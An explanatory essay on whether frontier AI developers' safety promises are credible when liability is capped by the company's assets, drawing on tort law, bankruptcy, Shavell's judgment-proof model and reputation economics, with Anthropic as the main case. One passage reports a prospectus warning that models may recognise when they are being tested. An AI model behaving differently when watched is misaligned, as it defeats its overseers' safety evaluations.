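# Whether AI developers' safety commitments are credible when only the company's assets stand behind them

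## What developers promise, and what a company can lose

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Several of them acknowledge that such systems could do grave damage, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. In response, they have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, secure them against theft, and delay or stop any model they cannot make safe. Each of these is a safety commitment, which is a developer's stated promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety, whether or not the law enforces it.

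A company can pay damages only up to what it has. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that, under American tort law, the threat of damages therefore cannot give a company enough financial reason to avoid harms that would cost more than the company is worth. Many safety commitments are also weak because the developer wrote them and may rewrite them. How far anyone should rely on them depends on what the developer would lose by breaking or rewriting them.

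### The promises and their legal force

Safety commitments are typically conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the pattern: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs time to add them. Developers publish these conditions in frontier safety policies, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

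Developers make most of these promises to the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had personally recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

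Developers also make promises to governments and business customers. In May 2026, according to the consultancy EY, several leading developers voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, access to new models before release. According to The Next Web, a presidential order in June also invited companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, while an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. In service agreements with business customers, developers typically promise to keep the customers' data secure and not to train models on it without permission.

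In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic in effect makes promises to rival developers. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it has done so.

The most unusual recipients of promises are the AI systems themselves. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has forbidden users to treat its Claude models with persistent and purposeless cruelty, and the models can end abusive conversations (Infobae, *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude*, 2026). *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) considers bargains in which an AI system agrees to be safe and useful for some years and people agree to compensate it afterwards. AI systems are not legal persons, so they could not sue a developer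 that broke its promise.

The consequences a developer can face for breaking a promise depend less on who received it than on its legal form. A policy that the company may amend binds it least. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework" and a "living document". The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that elects some of the directors. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It says the goals in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

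A public representation is a statement that outsiders may rely on, such as Anthropic's (2025) account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements that affected what they paid for shares. Both remedies work better against false claims about the present than against broken plans, because a company that honestly announced an intention and later dropped it has usually deceived nobody. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) challenges the assumption that voluntary commitments cannot be enforced, and negligence law partly supports that view. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so a precaution that most developers adopt can become one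 that a court expects. But a court will consider the matter only after someone has been injured.

A contract is firmer than a safety policy because the other party can sue to enforce it. Outsiders generally cannot, so a customer may enforce the data clause in its own agreement, but that agreement gives no claim to a stranger whom the model injures. Developers do accept strict terms when a supplier insists on them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reproduces a report that the company must pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity under mostly noncancelable contracts. The promises in Anthropic's safety policy have no such terms.

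Finally, a statute binds every developer it covers, and a public authority can enforce it without waiting for a victim. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies served as a foundation for that law and for others in New York and the European Union. But Anthropic meets the Californian requirements through a separate compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this document is weaker than the company's own policy and contains nothing binding on models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, the statute does not back Anthropic's stronger promise.

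### Limited liability and bankruptcy

Before its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people might sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Under the rule of limited liability, a company's shareholders are not responsible for its debts, so an investor who bought one share at the offer price of $83 can lose at most $83, whatever a court orders the company to pay.

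Legislatures grant this protection because it lets strangers pool their money. Without it, a court could make the richest shareholder pay all of the company's debts, so investors would have to watch the managers and each other's wealth, and nobody could safely spread savings over many companies. Frontier AI relies heavily on such pooling. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. Defenders of the rule add that lenders know about it and can charge a risky company more interest. This is a fair answer for lenders, but accident victims never agreed to lend the company anything and had no chance to charge for the risk.

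Courts occasionally hold a company's owners liable for its debts, which American lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They do this mainly when owners have abused the corporate form, for example by mixing the company's money with their own or using the company to commit fraud. Underfunding the company is seldom enough on its own. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that dividing the fleet did not by itself make him personally liable. Courts have hardly ever pierced the veil to reach the dispersed shareholders of a listed company.

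A parent company is a shareholder too and has the same protection, unless it ran the dangerous activity itself. The US Supreme Court took that view in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case. The exception could matter for a laboratory inside a larger group, such as Google DeepMind. Individual managers and engineers are also liable for wrongs they commit personally, although few could pay much. A bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover money that an insolvent company paid to its owners.

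When a company owes more in damages than it can pay, the dispute usually ends up in bankruptcy court. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing immediately halts most lawsuits against the company, and the victims must prove their claims alongside its other creditors. Lenders with collateral collect first, up to its value. The costs of the proceedings and certain wages and taxes come next. The remaining creditors, who normally include accident victims, bondholders and suppliers, divide what is left in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last and often get nothing. The company may then close, or it may shed its unpaid debts under a court-approved plan and continue operating, often with new owners.

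Suppose a developer's assets sell for $10 billion in a forced sale. A bank has collateral for a $4 billion loan, victims have won $20 billion in damages, and bondholders and computing suppliers claim another $10 billion. The bank takes its $4 billion. The other creditors, whose claims total $30 billion, share the remaining $6 billion and get 20 cents on the dollar, so the victims collect $4 billion. The victims' $4 billion is the developer's reachable assets, meaning the amount victims could collect after other claims on the company and losses in a forced sale.

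Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) names this as one of three main reasons frontier developers underinvest in safety, along with competition among them and slow regulation. An article in Noema argues that after some conceivable AI disasters, nobody could enforce a judgment at all.

### When a promise is credible

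A promise is sincere if the person making it means it, and credible if that person will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. A promise can easily be one without the other. A chief executive may intend to hold back a dangerous model but, two years later, face a rival about to release its own and shareholders who want revenue. A company that resents its computing bills will keep paying them because the supplier would otherwise sue. Anthropic makes a similar judgment about itself when it writes of its more ambitious industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

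Credibility therefore comes down to a comparison of costs and gains. A promise is credible if

G ≤ q × min(D, A) + R

Here G is what the developer would gain by breaking the promise, and q is the chance that the breach is detected and punished. D is the damages due, A is the developer's reachable assets, and min(D, A) is the smaller of the two, since a developer pays no more than it owes and no more than it has. R is everything else the developer would lose, such as customers, staff, the goodwill of regulators or the value of the business as a going concern, adjusted for the chance that these losses never come. R also includes personal honour, at least while the people who gave their word remain in charge. Nardo, writing about promises to AI systems, expects most of their credibility to come from the character of particular people rather than from any legal mechanism.

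Suppose the developer from the bankruptcy example could gain $3 billion by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised. It would have a 50% chance of being punished for this.

| Situation | D | A | q × min(D, A) | R needed for credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same breach by a richer developer | 20 | 50 | 10 | none |
| The developer in the example | 20 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The same developer, with ten times the harm | 200 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
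| A breach that injures nobody | 0 | any | 0 | 3 |

If the harm were ten times as large, the victims would collect less than 50% more, because their larger claim would only take a bigger share of the same $6 billion from the other creditors. Better detection would do more to deter this developer. If it raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, the original $20 billion claim would cost the developer $3.2 billion on average, more than it stood to gain.

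### Breach and harm

Courts award damages for harm, and many breaches of a safety commitment harm no one. If Anthropic set a new model to work on its successor after three days instead of 14, no one would have an injury or financial loss to sue over. Even when someone is harmed, they must trace the harm to the developer's conduct. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never find out that AI was involved. A regulator with the right powers has an easier task because it can fine a company for skipping a required test even if the model proves harmless.

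A developer may also keep every promise and still hurt people. It would ordinarily owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care, but under strict liability it would owe damages regardless. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and the Noema article argues that they should also apply it to creating powerful AI systems.

A developer breaks no promise in force if it amends its policy the day before releasing a model that the old policy would have barred. Unless the model injures someone, D is zero and only R deters the developer.

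Usually nobody knows in advance whether a breach will hurt anyone, and this uncertainty makes the limit on assets more severe than the average damages would suggest. Suppose that skipping the tests carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and that the developer is the richer one, with $50 billion within reach of a court. The damages average $10 billion, a fifth of those assets. But the developer owes nothing in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case it owes $1 trillion and pays only $50 billion, so its average payment is $500 million. A 50% chance of escaping punishment reduces that to $250 million, against a gain of $3 billion. R would have to make up the other $2.75 billion.

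## The view that promises are worth no more than the assets behind them

People who distrust developers' safety promises often start from the limit on what a developer can pay in damages. If a developer can lose only $50 billion in court, they conclude, its promise to prevent a $1 trillion disaster has only $50 billion behind it. The argument assumes only that the company weighs costs against benefits and that its managers act for its shareholders, not that anyone acts in bad faith. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the argument its standard form 40 years ago.

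### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers a firm that could cause an accident and can make one less likely by taking care. Let x be the cost of care, H the harm an accident would do and A the firm's assets. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm takes more care, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. Society as a whole does best if the firm minimises the cost of care plus the average harm:

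x + p(x) × H

Suppose the law makes the firm pay for any harm it causes. If H is larger than A, the firm can pay only A, so it minimises

x + p(x) × A

Once a harm exceeds the firm's assets, its size no longer affects the firm's decisions. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

Society would want the firm to spend on care until the last dollar reduces average harm by one dollar, but the firm stops when the last dollar reduces its own average payment by one dollar. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, another dollar of care at that point would still prevent about $10 of average harm. A firm with very few assets spends nothing on care.

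For example, suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its model could cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. A $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. Society would benefit, but the developer would decline because it can pay no more than its $100 billion in assets, so its expected payment would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would take the precaution only if it had at least $400 billion in assets, because 0.5% of $400 billion is $2 billion.

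A promise to take this precaution would not change the figures the developer faced when the time came to pay for it. Breaking the promise would save the developer $2 billion and add $0.5 billion to the damages it pays on average. The promise would be credible only if the developer also stood to lose at least $1.5 billion in some other way, such as through lost customers.

Shavell points out that limited assets also distort the decision whether to engage in a risky activity at all. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. Similarly, suppose the developer's model would earn $4 billion. Even with the precaution, the model would cost society $7 billion on average ($2 billion for the precaution and $5 billion in harm), so the developer should not release it. But without the precaution,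 the developer expects to pay only $1 billion in damages, so it releases the model for an average profit of $3 billion.

Insurance could in principle correct both decisions, but the firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $10 billion but save it from a loss that averages only $1 billion. The other nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. Some reformers therefore want to make insurance compulsory.

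### Strict liability and negligence

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, if a court would require the $2 billion precaution, a developer that took it would owe nothing for a disaster that happened anyway.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's average cost without the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |
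| Developer's average cost with the precaution | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Assets at which the precaution pays for itself | $400 billion | $200 billion |

The developer with $100 billion declines under either rule, but it would need only half as much in assets to accept under negligence as under strict liability. Shavell explains that taking proper care removes a firm's liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. A negligence rule can therefore lead a firm to take proper care even if its assets are smaller than the harm it might do.

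Negligence liability does less to discourage the activity itself. A developer that has taken the required precaution can ignore the remaining $5 billion of average harm, however rich it is. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who wrote the Noema article in favour of strict liability for AI, compares this with driving. After an accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model.

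To find a developer negligent, a court must also know which precautions to require. Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field" whose best practices are still being researched. If the $2 billion precaution is too new for a court to expect it, a developer can skip it without being negligent.

### Limited liability as an option

Shavell's firm does too little to reduce a risk that it would still prefer to avoid. Limited liability can also make a risk attractive. Shareholders keep the gains and can hand an insolvent company to its creditors, so their position resembles holding an option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder uses the right only when it is profitable, and so gains from large price rises without suffering from large falls.

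In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a founding paper of modern corporate finance, Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained that once a company has borrowed, its owners may prefer a risky project to a safer one that is worth more overall, because the lenders will bear much of any loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

Victims of an accident can bear the loss in the same way. Suppose a cautious plan would make a developer worth $110 billion for certain, while a faster plan would make it worth $112 billion but carry a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. After subtracting the average harm of $10 billion, the faster plan is worth $102 billion to society, less than the cautious one. But shareholders would have a 99% chance of owning $112 billion and a 1% chance of owning nothing, which averages about $110.9 billion, so they prefer the faster plan. Their right to hand over the company instead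 of paying for the whole disaster is worth about $8.9 billion to them, and the potential victims are paid nothing for bearing the risk.

Jensen and Meckling focused mainly on lenders, who can foresee risk-shifting and write limits on it into the loan agreement, whereas potential accident victims have no such agreement.

On this argument, a developer's safety promise is least reliable when the company is falling behind, because its shareholders then have little left to lose. If a developer is running out of money and a rival is about to overtake it, rushing out an untested model might save the company, and failure would cost the shareholders only what they were about to lose anyway. Managers may be more cautious, since they depend on a single job while shareholders can spread their savings over many companies.

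### The argument applied to AI

The policy analyst Dean Ball has applied the argument to Anthropic. In his example, which *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes at length, someone uses one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts the company's value at $800 billion, less than a sixth of the harm. He concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them money today. His comparison is generous to the company, because much of a developer's market value depends on customers and staff who might leave after a disaster. How much victims could collect is a separate question about the company's finances.

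In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball warns that lawsuits against developers could end the software industry's dynamism. He also believes that liability only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophe, partly because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If he is right, developers may take even less care than Shavell's firm, which at least takes its own ruin into account.

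Baker accepts Ball's reasoning but thinks "little incentive" is an overstatement. He supposes that the $5 trillion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and that losing $400 billion would bankrupt the developer. Preventing the attack is then worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the developer. In his model, the first precautions achieve the most, and the developer spends $13.3 million on precautions when the ideal amount for society is $35.2 million. It therefore spends 38% of the ideal amount even though it would bear only 8% of the harm. Precautions and average harm together still cost society about $122 million, compared with $44 million if the developer spent the ideal amount.

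How far a developer falls short therefore depends on which precautions it can buy. Baker's developer can buy safety a little at a time and buys the most effective part, whereas the developer in the earlier example had to choose between a $2 billion precaution and none, and chose none. A promise to delay a valuable model for months is closer to the second case.

Ball's example also assumes that a court would hold Anthropic responsible for what a hacker did. Weil doubts that courts would do so under current law if the developer had done the standard training and testing and someone then got around the model's safeguards. In that case the developer might pay nothing, and the size of its assets would not matter.

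Weil (2024) wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but accepts in *The limits of liability* that it has trouble with harms too large for any court to make a developer pay. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and a lesser catastrophe might still destroy the legal system that would award damages.

This problem differs from insolvency. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who escape liability, which earlier economists had treated as one problem. More assets help only with the first. If no court survives, a developer worth $10 trillion has no more to fear from a lawsuit than one worth $10 million. When injurers sometimes escape liability, the usual remedy is to multiply damages, so that if courts hold one in four liable, that one pays four times the harm it caused.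 This remedy fails if the chance of paying is zero.

The developer's managers and shareholders have a strong personal reason to be careful, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. But that reason covers only their own lives and those of the people they care about. They might accept a risk to themselves in return for wealth or fame, and so impose the same risk on eight billion people who get neither. They may also underestimate the risk.

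### When limited assets produce too much care

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but does not reduce the firm's assets. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered care that costs money and found that a firm facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Victims cannot collect money the firm has already spent on safety. If an accident then bankrupts the firm, it would have lost that money anyway, so the firm bears less than the full cost of care.

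Suppose a company has $100 billion and a 50% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. For $10 billion, it can reduce the chance to 42%. This lowers the average harm by only $8 billion, so the precaution costs more than it saves. The company still buys it, because doing so cuts its own average loss from $50 billion to $47.8 billion. With the precaution, it has a 42% chance of losing everything and a 58% chance of losing only the $10 billion it spent.

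This discount on care is too small to matter for a rare catastrophe, because it is proportional to the chance of an accident. In the $1,000 billion example, the discount on the $2 billion precaution is $10 million, which lowers the assets at which the precaution pays for itself from $400 billion to $398 billion. The discount can lead to too much care, but rarely would here. By the equations in Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), when the right amount of care leaves a 0.5% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster, the developer would take too much only if it still had more than $995 billion after paying for that care. Delaying a release is discounted too, because victims would have collected some of the lost revenue after a disaster, but that discount is also small when the chance of disaster is small.

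MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Shavell's ranking holds in the AI example, because the developer needs $398 billion under strict liability and still only $200 billion under negligence.

Another qualification to Shavell's model matters more for AI. The model covers only precautions that make an accident less likely, such as a ship's navigation equipment. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) distinguishes these from precautions that make an accident less harmful, such as lifeboats. A company that would go bankrupt with or without lifeboats has no financial reason to buy them. A company has a financial reason to buy them only if they would reduce the harm so much that it could pay the damages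 and still be better off than without them.

AI developers can also take both kinds of precaution. Testing a model and securing it against theft mainly make disaster less likely. Releasing it to a few users first, watching how they use it and being able to withdraw it quickly can limit the damage. Suppose that a $2 billion shutdown system would reduce an accident's harm from $1,000 billion to $50 billion but leave the chance of an accident at 1%. Average harm to society would fall by $9.5 billion. The developer with $100 billion would pay $2 billion for the system and $0.5 billion in average damages. Without the system, it would pay only $1 billion in average damages. It therefore skips the system, although it could pay the reduced damages twice over. The system would save the developer money only if it had more than $250 billion in assets.

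The developer has more reason to prevent an accident if it skips the shutdown system, because an accident would then cost it $100 billion instead of $50 billion. Halving the 1% chance of an accident is worth $0.5 billion to it, twice as much as with the system. It may therefore spend more on prevention than it would under the best plan, which includes the shutdown system. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect, and it can arise even when care costs no money.

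Substitution is a more plausible description of AI development than the discount on care, because it does not need a high chance of disaster. But it is not reassuring, because the developer still takes too little care for the danger that remains. Without the shutdown system, halving the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster is worth $5 billion to society but only a tenth of that to the developer. The developer takes too much care only in comparison with a plan it has rejected.

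Many precautions make a disaster both less likely and less harmful. Restricting a model's access to the internet, for instance, could prevent some attacks and contain others. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that a company can spend too much on such measures only if the last dollar reduces the harm a disaster would cause by less than a dollar. At a 1% risk, this means that more than 99% of that dollar's benefit must come from making the disaster less likely. Few of the measures that developers promise are likely to meet this condition. Financial backing is weakest for measures that would limit the damage from a disaster the developer could not survive anyway.

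## The view that developers have more to lose than a court could take

In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only the assets it already has. A developer can also lose customers, staff, investors and political allies, all without a court ruling. Much of its value lies in profits it has yet to earn. Before Anthropic's share sale, CBS News reported that the company's expected value of more than $1 trillion depended on the continued spread of AI. A broken safety promise that frightened customers away could destroy much of that value even if nobody sued.

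These future profits can change the earlier calculation, in which the developer with $100 billion in assets refused a $2 billion precaution that only a company with at least $400 billion to lose would buy. Suppose a disaster would also cost its shareholders $300 billion in future profits, because customers left or creditors took over the business. The shareholders would then have $400 billion at stake, and the precaution would just pay for itself. They would still refuse it if it cost $3 billion, even though it would prevent $5 billion of harm on average, because they could lose no more than $400 billion.

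### Future profit as security for a promise

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Klein and Leffler asked when a firm would keep a costly promise that no court would enforce. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers cannot judge a product until they have bought it. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all its customers find out and stop trusting it.

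The firm may break its promise even if it is certain to lose every customer by doing so. When competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. It keeps its promise only if customers pay enough above cost that their future business is worth more than the gain from cheating them once.

Let π be the firm's yearly profit if it keeps its promise, C its profit in the year it cheats, and r its discount rate, which measures how much less it values money that arrives a year later. In simplified form, the firm keeps its promise if

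C − π < π / r

The left side is the extra profit from cheating, and the right side is the value of all the later profits the firm gives up.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from customers who trust it. If it broke a safety promise, it could earn $30 billion this year, $20 billion more than usual, but nothing after that.

| What the developer expects if it keeps its promise | Value of later profits | Does it keep the promise? |
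|---|---|---|
| Steady profits, discounted at 10% | $100 billion | Yes |
| Profits growing 5% a year, discounted at 10% | $210 billion | Yes |
| Steady profits, discounted at 60% | $16.7 billion | No |
| Only two more years of profits, discounted at 10% | $17.4 billion | No |
| A 30% chance each year of losing the business to a rival, discounted at 10% | $17.5 billion | No |

If profits are steady, the answer changes at a discount rate of 50%. At the ordinary 10% rate, it changes once the yearly chance of losing the business exceeds about 27%.

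A short future weakens a firm's promises even more if customers know when it will end. Klein and Leffler explain that customers who know which year will be a firm's last expect it to cheat then, so they refuse to pay extra for a promise that year. With no future premium to lose, the firm would also cheat the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Promises can remain credible if nobody knows when the end will come.

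Most of what a frontier developer could lose by breaking its word is the value of its expected growth. According to thezvi, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Investors who value such a company at more than $1 trillion are paying mainly for profits they expect in later years. If they lost faith in the AI boom for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct, it would have less to lose by breaking its word.

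Klein and Leffler add that money a firm cannot recover when customers leave, such as spending on advertising or specialised equipment, works like collateral. Anthropic's noncancelable computing contracts should have this effect, because the company would still owe the payments after losing its customers. But it also owes them while it holds back a model for safety reasons, so the contracts give it a strong reason to keep its customers and an equally strong reason not to delay a release. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and make default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

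A company with many products may have more to lose by breaking a promise. Klein and Leffler note that if customers punish a firm by abandoning all its products, the firm risks its sales of every product each time it breaks a promise about one. Google could in principle lose search users over a broken promise about its AI models, though only if those users cared enough to switch.

### Why a developer that can pay may still be careless

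Trout (2025) concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that inability to pay damages is not the main distortion in the largest developers' incentives, although it may be a serious one for start-ups. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. His employer did not fund the research, but it could profit if lawmakers accepted his view that insurers can also correct many other distortions.

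The conclusion surprised Trout, who had earlier treated inability to pay as the main problem. He found that the largest technology groups could easily absorb a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. That is a fiftieth of the $1,000 billion disaster in the earlier examples, so his finding does not show that these companies could pay for a catastrophe. He also has a gut feeling, which may be right, that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

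Trout considers several other distortions "equally if not more significant" and does not rank them against each other. One is the race for market share. The leaders of these companies say advanced AI could decide humanity's future, so they may regard second place as ruinous. Competition pushes developers to fix faults that annoy customers, such as chatbots inventing facts, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, so a developer in a hurry has reason to put that work off.

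Trout supports this with a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples included everyday problems like biased decisions, and he infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. However, the survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' spending.

Safety research also helps rivals, who can often copy a new method without paying for it. Suppose a project costs $3 billion and would save each of four developers $2 billion. Together they would save $8 billion, but none would pay for the project alone. Trout expects developers to underinvest most in exploratory research, where they must spend heavily before they know whether anything will work.

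Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier AI developer could likewise bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

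If a disaster wiped $200 billion off the combined value of five equal developers, the one that caused it would lose only $40 billion and its rivals would lose the other $160 billion. Because careful developers would lose value too, each can protect less of its future profit through its own good conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' reasons to be responsible, and this may be one way that happens.

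A shared reputation can also lead companies to police each other. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and presses weak operators to improve. Trout considers it unusually effective, but he also credits federal regulators, who can revoke a plant's licence. He sees the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, as at most the beginnings of such a body.

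Overconfidence is the remaining distortion. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic, and their investors reward risk-taking. Trout argues that the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Frequent accidents would correct this mistake, but catastrophes are too rare to correct it in time.

This problem would remain even if every developer had good intentions. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

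Giving developers more assets would not remove any of these distortions. The race increases what a developer gains by breaking a promise, while a shared reputation and overconfidence reduce what it expects to lose. If Trout is right, people who worry mainly about developers' assets have misjudged the problem, but that gives them no more reason to trust the promises.

### Who would notice, and who would leave

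Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer learns of a breach. Customers soon notice if a chatbot gives bad answers, but they may never learn that its developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities. If the developer with $100 billion of future profits has only a 1 in 100 chance of exposure, because only a disaster would reveal the breach, it expects to lose $1 billion by a breach that gains it $20 billion.

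Outsiders can spot changes to a published policy much more easily than they can observe what happens inside a laboratory. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to one dropped commitment on the day Anthropic released the model concerned, although the company had not flagged the change in its main version history.

Sometimes even the developer cannot be sure that its model is safe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which limits the company's ability to judge their safety, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. A developer could then run every promised test, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model. Customers could not tell that developer from one that had tested carelessly.

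Customers who did learn of a breach might not mind. Amodei has argued that Anthropic succeeds commercially because it builds safe AI, since businesses want models they can understand and control (summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). This is plausible when the businesses themselves would suffer the harm. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records or invent figures. But it gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger making a biological weapon, and may find them a nuisance if they block legitimate questions.

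Trout makes the same distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt other people. Buyers pay less for a product they think might injure them, so companies already lose money from the first kind. For the second kind, such as pollution, he expects companies to need much more pressure from the courts. He bases this mainly on economic theory. Customers may also leave because they have moral objections or fear for their own reputations, but many would have to leave to deter the developer. If a tenth of the example developer's customers left, it would lose $10 billion in later profits, which is less than its $20 billion gain.

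Staff can see more than customers can, and they can leave easily because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned. No developer can ignore a threat on that scale. But these employees were defending their chief executive, not enforcing a safety promise. Many staff also own shares in their employer, so a costly delay would hurt them too.

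Governments could punish a developer by withholding contracts or passing stricter laws. But the United States does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, so a developer cannot lose its licence the way a nuclear operator can. Trout also points out that officials increasingly regard the industry as vital to national security and the economy. After a disaster, they might support the company responsible with loans or contracts, and a developer that expects such help has less reason to fear causing one.

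### A decisive lead or imminent failure

Customers can punish a developer only if they can buy from another one. A developer that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals may believe that customers will soon need its models whether or not they trust it. Suppose breaking a promise would raise its chance of winning a $5 trillion market from 20% to 25%. The breach would be worth $250 billion on average, so it would be profitable even if it were certain to be exposed and cost the developer the $100 billion of future profits in the earlier example. Expected growth gives a developer a reason to keep its promises only if that growth depends on customers' trust, and in a race it may depend on finishing first.

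At the other extreme, a developer close to failure has few future profits to protect. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners who lose their company also lose its later profits. If an accident is the main threat to the company's survival, the prospect of losing those profits makes owners more careful, sometimes too careful. If weak profits are the main threat, they spend even less on safety than Shavell's firm would, because the expense could put the company out of business.

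Some evidence fits this pattern. Trout cites studies, including one of airlines, that found companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. He acknowledges that these companies may have lacked the money for safety. He placed AI start-ups in the dangerous group because in 2025 they were losing large sums and their investors demanded rapid growth. Anthropic has since started taking in more cash than it spends, according to thezvi, so it no longer fits that description well.

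A profitable developer can still fear falling behind. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and offers to slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has since adopted its 14-day wait on its own, though Amodei had wanted a longer one.

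## How much developers could pay

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, but people injured by one of its models could not have collected nearly that much. The company had roughly $230 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it had promised to spend about four times that, nearly all of it on computing.
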